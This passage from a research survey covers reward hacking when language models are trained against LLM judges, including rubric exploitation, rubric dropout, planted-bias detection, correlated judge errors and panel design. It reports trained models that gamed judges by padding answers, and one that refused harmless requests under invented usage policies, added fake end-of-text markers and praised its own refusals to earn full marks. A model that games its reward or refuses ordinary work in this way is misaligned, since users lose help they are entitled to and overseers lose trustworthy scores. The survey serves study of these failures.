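The sums run over every criterion on every test prompt, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not credit it 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject it.

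Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. All three panel members reject the criterion with a weight of 3 and one of those with a weight of 1. The exploitation rate is then (3 + 1)/10, or 40%. If two of the three also reject the criterion with a weight of 5, the rate stays at 40% because only unanimous rejections count, but it would be 90% under a majority rule.

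| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training (medicine / science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% / 92% | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the panel's standard, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria on the untrained model's answers. By the end of training, about two-thirds of the new credits it gave were wrong. Checking its accuracy on ordinary answers would have given little warning.

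The exploitation rate is a share of new credits, so it can rise either because gaming increases or because real improvements run out. Both seem to have happened. With the weak judge, the panel's score for medical answers rose from about 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36 while the training judge's score kept climbing. By the panel's reading of the rubric, the model ended up better than it started, but the last few hundred steps didn't improve it.

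As an outside check, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor a panel member, graded the answers. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

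Using larger models did not reduce exploitation. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the panel gave them higher scores overall, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

### How the training judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each wrong credit, 53,447 in all, and grouped the descriptions into three types of similar frequency:

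- In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit for part of a requirement. A criterion might ask for a recommendation and a warning, and the answer contained only the recommendation.
- In 35%, it credited something that the answer had left unsaid, often because the surrounding text made it plausible.
- In 29%, it accepted something merely related, such as a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim.

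The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training or between subjects. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect general difficulties in checking rubrics rather than the weaknesses of one model. If so, panel members may make some of the same errors, and this analysis would miss them because it includes only the credits that the whole panel rejected.

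### A warning signal without a second judge

Running three models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a signal that uses only the model being trained. They show the model the rubric and have it write answers that follow it. They then calculate the probability the same model assigns to each word of those answers, with and without the rubric. The average difference in log-probability is the self-internalization gap. A gap near zero means the model already writes much as it would if it were given the rubric.

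In each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising to the end or close to it. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training.

The method still needs a good rubric, because it treats the model's answers to the rubric as the target. Even a perfectly applied rubric can reward the wrong things, and if following it makes answers worse, the gap will close as quality falls.

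### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to answers from the original model. When the panel of three models judged the answers using the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%.

| Quality rated | Original model | Trained model |
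|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and contained more false claims. The rubrics encouraged this kind of writing. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving things out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of correctness and restraint criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%.

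Listing the facts a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. A model can therefore earn marks by adding plausible material, even if some of it is wrong or unwanted. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation because they didn't retrain the model with a different balance of criteria. HealthBench, which gives 22.5% of its weight to correctness and restraint, showed a milder version of the same pattern, with the overall rating falling by 0.24 instead of 1.02.

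The instructions for the comparison without rubrics asked the judges to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That seems like reasonable advice for medicine, but it probably widened the original model's lead.

Still, the result shows a limit of the two-judge design. A new judge with the old rubric can catch mistakes in applying the criteria, but not omissions in the criteria themselves. Evaluators therefore need to hold out criteria as well as judges.

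### Holding out the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) keeps the evaluation judge the same and changes only the criteria. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics, then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade its HealthBench answers against two sets of criteria. On the detailed criteria for each case, which resemble those used in training, the score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On held-out criteria that physicians had agreed on, it fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

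The held-out criteria measure whether an answer makes the right decision for the person asking, such as clearly stating an emergency referral. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. In another case, it did not advise calling an ambulance until more than 2,000 characters into its answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave out important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead blames adding up marks, because a model that misses the crucial decision can recover the points with easy extras. The researchers edited 300 of the untrained model's answers to measure how different changes affected the reward. Naming another relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

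They then grouped the same criteria, word for word, so that a group earned credit only if the answer met all of them. After training with this reward, the score on the held-out criteria was 34.9 instead of 26.0. Their full method, which also rewrites each group and adds conditions that cancel its credit, reached 36.8. A simpler reward, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score, reached 36.7. Limiting answer length made answers 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the low score.

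These results show that adding up marks contributes to the problem, but the best of these methods recovered less than half of the loss. The two explanations are also compatible, since padding raises scores most when the rubric has no penalty for it and the marks for extras can make up for a serious omission. The untrained model was not better in every way, since its cautious answers did well on the physicians' criteria but left out much of what the detailed rubrics required.

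The effect of training on a rubric also depends on the task, and it doesn't always make answers worse. In a comparison across four subjects, scores on held-out criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Judges who saw no rubric also nearly always preferred the trained model's writing.

### Randomly dropping criteria

Yang and colleagues tested models using prompts, criteria and a judge that were all held out from training. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested them every 20 steps on the hardest part of HealthBench and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. GPT-4o-mini and the held-out judge, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the test answers, using rubrics that shared no criteria with the training rubrics. Sonnet cost at least 20 times as much, which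 is why developers tend to train with the cheaper judge.

For the largest model, the held-out judge's score on the medical questions peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same test answers kept rising, to 72%. On the science questions, the held-out score fell by almost 22 points from its peak. By then the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

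A fixed rubric rewards such habits because many criteria are general ("well-organized", for instance) and appear on many prompts. Once a model learns an easy way to satisfy one, every training step rewards it again. Yang and colleagues' remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. The training method compares several answers to the same prompt, so it scores them all with the same reduced rubric. Testing always uses the full rubric.

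Suppose one answer beats a rival by meeting a single criterion worth 4 points, and another beats it by meeting four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average, but the first answer's lead disappears half the time and the second's only one time in 16. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a single trick less reliable than the reward for a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

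The table shows the held-out judge's average score late in training, over steps 400 to 600.

| Model size | Subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
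| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science gains of up to 7 points look substantial. The medical gains are harder to distinguish from chance, because almost every figure comes from a single training run. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run that used 50% dropout, it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, which is no better than training without dropout.

Rubrics often state the same requirement in several ways, so a shortcut can still work when dropout removes only one version. If three criteria are near-duplicates, independent 50% dropout removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which removes all three half the time. This added 0.8 to 2.8 points in the comparisons they report, although the largest gain relies on the weaker of the two medical runs just mentioned.

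Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. With 50% dropout, the largest model's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were similar. A developer who trained without dropout and stopped at the peak would have had a science score of 67.5, about 10 points above the average late in training with dropout. But finding that peak requires regular checks with a held-out judge, and a judge used to choose a checkpoint is no longer fully held out.

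Dropout also can't add a criterion that the rubric never contained. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this before training by having a language model write bad answers that earn full marks, then revising the rubric until they no longer do.

### Planting a known bias

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a model has begun to exploit one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this by introducing a bias themselves. An LLM judge gave each answer a normal rubric score, and the researchers added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature. They trained the model on the total and tracked the normal score separately.

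The experiments tested four features: particular words, a warm closing tone, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. Testing each feature on two tasks, instruction following and HealthBench, took eight training runs of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of them. The exceptions were tone in instruction following and format in HealthBench, both rare in normal answers to those tasks.

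Wang and colleagues then asked why the model found some biases much sooner than others. For the first 60 steps, before any gaming had started, they compared the odds of the feature appearing in a good answer with the odds of it appearing in a poor one. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

| Planted bias | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
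| Tone | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |
| Format | Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |

The model was quickest to exploit features that were about as common in good answers as in poor ones. This is likely because training for quality doesn't discourage such features, so the model keeps producing them and the bonus can reinforce them. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so the model took much longer to learn to exploit it. Six runs can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that a short training test could miss a bias that a model would exploit in a longer run.

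The damage didn't always show up on a preference benchmark. After instruction training with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 33.3 after training without a planted bias. But on Arena-Hard it scored higher, 10.5 compared with 8.5, though this difference is small and may be noise. Wang and colleagues suspect that some habits a model learns by gaming one judge also appeal to Arena-Hard's judge.

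The researchers also built an AI agent to detect from training logs when gaming began. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate normal score or information about the planted bias. The agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, and wrote code to locate the change. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs, compared with 33 for the best general coding agent. Monitors that read samples of the model's reasoning at fixed intervals missed the gaming in three of the six runs, even when they could see the scores.

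The comparison covers only runs in which gaming occurred, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, which should be easier to spot than the mixture of biases in an ordinary judge. The normal score came from an LLM judge with its own biases, so a stable normal score does not guarantee stable quality.

### How far to trust the reference judges

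Nearly all of these findings rely on language models to measure quality. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their models against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as met or not met. The models on the judging panel scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to passes and fails. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

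Judged against the experts, the strong training judge did as well as the panel, and the weak one was only a few points worse. Yet in a separate test, the panel members agreed with each other on 95% to 97% of criteria. This is roughly what one would see if the panel members shared errors, although the figures are not directly comparable, because the measures and the answers differ, and experts also disagree among themselves.

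Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates conservative because they require all three panel members to reject a criterion. The rates are conservative relative to the panel, but this is less certain relative to people, since the experts sometimes passed criteria that the whole panel had rejected. The expert check also used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so it can't show whether the panel remains accurate on the long, claim-filled answers that training produced.

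The rubric experiments trained models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Similar curves at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters are some evidence that the pattern isn't limited to very small models. But a more capable model could behave differently. If it learned to write answers that also fool the held-out judge, the training judge's and held-out judge's scores would never diverge.

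## Training experiments in which held-out judges are fooled too

Small models have learned to write bad answers that score well with judges other than the one they trained against. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models that scored increasingly well with both the training judge and a much larger reference judge. The researchers read one model's answers and found that it was refusing harmless requests and adding text that made the refusals look correct.

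### A reference judge that rewarded refusals

The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It scored answers to a wide range of prompts on a scale from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of these scored answers to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score immediately. Liu and colleagues trained the reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and scores, and then to predict the scores through reinforcement learning.

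Liu and colleagues used these judges to train three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, while gpt-oss-120b graded their answers to 1,000 test prompts. With non-reasoning judges, the results resembled those of Gao and colleagues. Most of the trained models eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, but the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did penalising movement away from the starting model.

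When models were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them kept rising. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the models had found a new strategy. Anyone looking only at the two score curves would have concluded that the training had worked.

Liu and colleagues inspected over 100 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The model consistently declined the request, citing a usage policy that it had made up to fit what the user asked for. It then added text suggesting that the answer had ended, followed by a favourable assessment of its own refusal. In one case the user had asked for a short essay about personal habits, and gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented policy and awarded full marks.

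The judge's instructions already warned against answers written to win a high score and marked where each answer began and ended. Liu and colleagues changed the format, content and structure of the instructions and added rules aimed at this particular trick, but none of the changes worked.

By the strict definition, gpt-oss-120b was not a held-out judge, because the training judge had learned from its scores. Learning from its written reasoning mattered too. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the scores alone, the models trained with those judges again did well with the training judge but badly with gpt-oss-120b. A judge that imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably also picks up its weaknesses, so a model that learns to exploit one can exploit the other.

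### The same model on Arena-Hard

GPT-4.1 was a better test because it had played no part in the training. It is a default judge for the second version of Arena-Hard, which has 250 creative writing prompts and 500 hard prompts, many about software or mathematics. It also compares answers in pairs, whereas gpt-oss-120b had scored them one at a time. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 as the judge, adjusted for style. Liu and colleagues trained the "pairwise" model, a second Llama model, with a reasoning judge that compares two answers.

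| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 8B, pairwise training judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 8B, single-answer training judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The first Llama model did much worse on the hard prompts. This may be because mathematics and programming give the judge more to check, but the baseline was also different (o3-mini instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash). Even so, its score of 39.1% is far above that of a Llama-based model with almost nine times as many parameters.

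The pairwise model did well on both sets, so hard prompts offered little protection. Its answers restated the user's request with extra requirements that those answers met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own requirements, which counted against the other answer. The pairwise model also praised its own work and inserted fake end-of-text markers.

The Llama results show that changing the judge, prompts and scoring format all at once is not always enough to expose gaming. But these experiments don't show that such tricks work on every judge. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Arena-Hard's other default judge, Gemini 2.5, because they expected GPT-4.1 to give more reproducible results. The two Qwen models they trained with single-answer judges also scored lower on Arena-Hard than the Llama model.

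### Agreement scores did not predict the outcome

Before training began, Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 test examples. On the scale used here, 100 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
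| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores alone | 86.0 | Showed similar gaming |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement led to a collapse and the one with the lowest did not, so agreement on ordinary answers didn't predict how gpt-oss-120b would rate the trained models or whether their answers would be good. The amount of reasoning seemed to matter more. Among the 8-billion-parameter judges, those that learned from shorter reasoning produced models that gpt-oss-120b rated lower on average.

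Gpt-oss-120b's falling scores were a warning that something was wrong in the non-reasoning runs. The reasoning runs had no such warning, and the researchers discovered the problem by reading the answers, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the reasoning judges were better.

### Why judges make the same mistakes

Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers then train them in similar ways, often on answers from other companies' models. As a result, the models tend to get the same questions wrong. Researchers measure this by recording which questions each model gets wrong and calculating the correlation between the models' errors.

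Even a moderate correlation matters a great deal after optimisation. Suppose two judges each wrongly accept 10% of bad answers, and their errors have a correlation ρ. If both have the same error rate p, the chance that the second judge accepts a bad answer that the first has accepted is

$$p + \rho(1-p)$$

A held-out judge would accept 10% of the bad answers that the first judge accepts if the two judges were uncorrelated, but 45% at a correlation of 0.39. Training against the first judge produces exactly those answers, so the 45% figure is the relevant one.

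The value of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested how well nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

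Choosing a judge from another developer usually helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used LLM judges to check product labels for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the human figures come from other research and all forecasters tend to be wrong together when an event is surprising.

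Models often agree on the particular wrong answer as well. When models failed a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors overlap more between more accurate models, so better judges could be harder to tell apart by their mistakes. It also found that two models, one sold by Google and the other by the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Neither company had publicly described a link between the models, so different brand names are weak evidence of independence.

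Some shared errors come from preferring answers that look good. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges on comparisons in which the more impressive-looking answer is deliberately the worse one. The judges' verdicts matched human labels only 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, and 72% of the judges did worse than chance. Always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time. On an easier set of comparisons, the median judge was right 89% of the time. The judges came from 21 model families, so a developer who found an answer that exploited this weakness could expect it to work on many of them.

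### Judges that grade themselves or their students

A judge may also prefer answers from its own model, which researchers call self-preference. Simple score comparisons can mislead because a model's own answers may be better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the average scores that ten judges gave their own answers and other models' answers. Kimi K2.6 scored its own answers 1.09 points higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other differences.

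*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) suggests a baseline for such tests, which is how often the judge wrongly favours an equally bad answer from a similarly capable model. If a judge favours its own bad answer on 40% of difficult questions and the other model's on 35%, self-preference accounts for only 5 points, and the rest is ordinary difficulty in judging.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the ranks other judges gave it. Every judge showed self-preference, and the effect was largest in two GPT models, but its size and which judges showed it most depended on the measure. These findings justify keeping a model from judging its own answers, but they do not support applying one standard correction to every judge.

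There is clearer evidence that judges are biased towards their students, meaning models trained on answers that the judge or a related model wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of the same base model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the copies against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

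Their leakage score is the gap between a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge and its average win rate across both judges, as a percentage of that average. If each teacher prefers its own student 60% of the time and the other student 40%, the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. The figures below are for students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
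|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

A score of 23.6% means that, in an otherwise even match, each judge would prefer its own student about 62% of the time. Leakage grew with the share of related answers in the training data, with no obvious threshold below which it disappeared. When the judge's model supplied only preferences between answers instead of the answers themselves, the score was 5.2%.

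Students of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage when those two models were the judges. All the high leakage scores involved Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that neither scores its own student higher than the other's. If so, replacing one judge with the other would do little to make an evaluation independent.

The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, though a small classifier trained for the task identified which student had written an answer 82.4% of the time. In a follow-up experiment, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic patterns cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. This suggests that students inherit a style their teacher rates highly, and that hiding model names from the judge won't remove the bias.

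### Agreement with other models and agreement with people

Judges that share a bias can agree closely with each other without agreeing with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,182 answers to questions about daily life, health and finance in eight Indian languages. Five LLM judges and three people rated each answer. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters' scores.

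| What they rated | Two people | Two LLM judges | One LLM judge and one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural use of language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented information | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the first two qualities, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. The gap was smaller for task requirements, which raters could check more objectively. Averaging more judges moved the result closer to the judges' shared view rather than the human one. Training judges made them use more of the rating scale but barely changed how well their ratings agreed with people's.

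Agreement also depends on how researchers calculate it. For task requirements, comparing a judge with the average of three people raises its correlation from 0.42 to 0.52. This exceeds the 0.47 correlation between two people only because an average is less noisy than one person's ratings.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges agreed on how comprehensive legal arguments were (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41), while human annotators hardly agreed (0.09). Each judge correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33). This may be partly because the consensus was noisy, although annotators' scores were usually within a point of each other.

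It also matters which people a judge agrees with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' scores but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' scores. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's did. So a judge that matches experts may poorly represent the users who vote on Arena, and vice versa.

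### How a panel combines its scores

Judge panels are a common response to the flaws of individual judges. A panel can average its judges' scores, take a majority vote or require unanimity, and correlated errors affect each method differently.

If a panel averages the scores of k judges whose errors have equal variance σ², and every pair has a correlation of ρ, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the variance of the average error as

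$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first does not. Comparing this variance with that of independent judges gives the panel's effective number of votes:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

| Error correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | No limit |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
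| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

At a correlation of 0.39, going from five judges to nine adds only about 0.2 of an effective vote. Reducing the correlation to 0.20 would add more than any number of extra judges.

Averaging works well against differences in strictness or taste between panel members. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models grade each other on MT-Bench, and three different models came first depending on the judge. In simulations, a single randomly chosen judge disagreed with the full panel about the top model 51% of the time. Rotating the same number of judgments among all five judges reduced this to 20%. But the simulations treated the panel's own average as the correct answer, so they can't detect biases that all five judges share.

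One of these judges, Qwen 2.5 7B, ranked itself joint first, although the panel ranked it last. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as consistent with self-preference. But Qwen's average scores for the five models ranged only from 7.87 to 8.02, so it may have been unable to tell them apart. A panel reduces the influence of such a judge in either case.

Majority voting relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If nine independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. The improvement is smaller if some comparisons mislead nearly every judge. Suppose each judge is right on 85% of ordinary comparisons but only 10% of misleading ones. If 20% of comparisons are misleading, each judge still averages 70%, but a majority of nine is right only about 80% of the time, because it is almost always wrong on the misleading comparisons.

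Training against the panel increases the share of misleading comparisons, because a bad answer can win those. If their share rises to 60%, a single judge and the panel of nine are both right about 40% of the time. A panel could therefore do well in a validation study but lose its whole advantage over a single judge once a developer trains against it.

Unanimity is stricter, since a bad answer has to get past every judge. For two judges with error rates p₁ and p₂, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives the chance that both accept a bad answer as

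$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two judges each accept 10% of bad answers, 1% of bad answers will get past both when their errors are independent, and 4.2% will when the correlation is 0.36. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the 4.2% to 3.3%, while halving each judge's error rate at the original correlation lowers it to 2.0%. In this example, making the judges more accurate helps more than making them more diverse.

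The same paper found a similar pattern in experiments that read models' judgments of true and false claims from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activations, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

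Requiring unanimity also excludes more good answers. If each judge independently rejects 10% of good answers, a panel of two rejects 19% and a panel of nine rejects 61%. This could push developers towards conventional answers that no judge rejects.

### What newer tests of panels found

Interest in LLM panels grew after a 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues reported that several smaller models from different families could outperform one large judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* argues that the 2024 paper showed an advantage over the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one.

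| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (the same task, other sentences) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better answer) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI question, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. More sophisticated ways of combining votes did not help much, and keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the effective number of votes to 1.9. People disagreed on many of the MNLI questions, so some of these errors may be reasonable alternative readings. On questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still had only about 2.7 effective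 votes.

A panel can still be a sensible choice when nobody knows which judge is best. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by more than 4 points. In *SynthAVE*, the panel outperformed every individual judge, even though its 21 combinations of models and instructions provided only about 2.6 effective votes. But in the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't identify which model is right.

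None of these tests optimised answers against the panel. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) did, by training a model to solve school mathematics problems using the average confidence of four models as the reward. The problems have known answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy without another judge. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the panel's reward kept rising.

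One of the four judges was the model in training, so the panel was not fully separate. The other three were fixed models from different developers, but including them didn't prevent gaming. Disagreement within a panel isn't a dependable warning either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that a panel can look most certain when all its members make the same mistake, because a shared error produces little disagreement.

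### When a judge counts as held out

A model can't serve as a held-out judge if it influenced training, even indirectly. This rules out any model that labelled data for the training judge, as gpt-oss-120b did, or that wrote that judge's rubrics or the reasoning it learned from.

The judge should not be one of the models it grades, and none of those models should have been trained on its answers or those of a recent model in its family. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check this, so an evaluation should at least report known links between the judge and the models, and include judges from several developers. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, for example, had one judge from OpenAI, which also made both training judges, and two from other companies.

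Even then, evaluators have to measure whether the two judges' errors are independent, because unrelated models can make the same mistakes. They could collect bad answers that the optimised model wrote and the training judge accepted, have people confirm that they are bad, and count how many the proposed held-out judge also accepts. If it accepts 10% of bad answers in general but 45% of these, its errors are far from independent of the training judge's. The held-out judge must also be accurate, because one that scores at random would make independent errors but provide no useful check.

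GPT-4.1 had no known role in Liu and colleagues' training, so anyone checking its history would probably have approved it as a judge. Testing GPT-4.1 on the trained model's highest-scoring answers would have exposed the problem, if people had read those answers first.

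## Tests of the judges themselves, and corrections for length and style

Most tests of LLM judges use pairs of answers from ordinary models, which were not written to fool a judge. Researchers establish which answer in each pair is better and count how often the judge picks it. This measures how reliable the judge is on typical answers, but not on the unusual ones that a model will learn to write if it is trained against that judge.

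### Tests on ordinary answers

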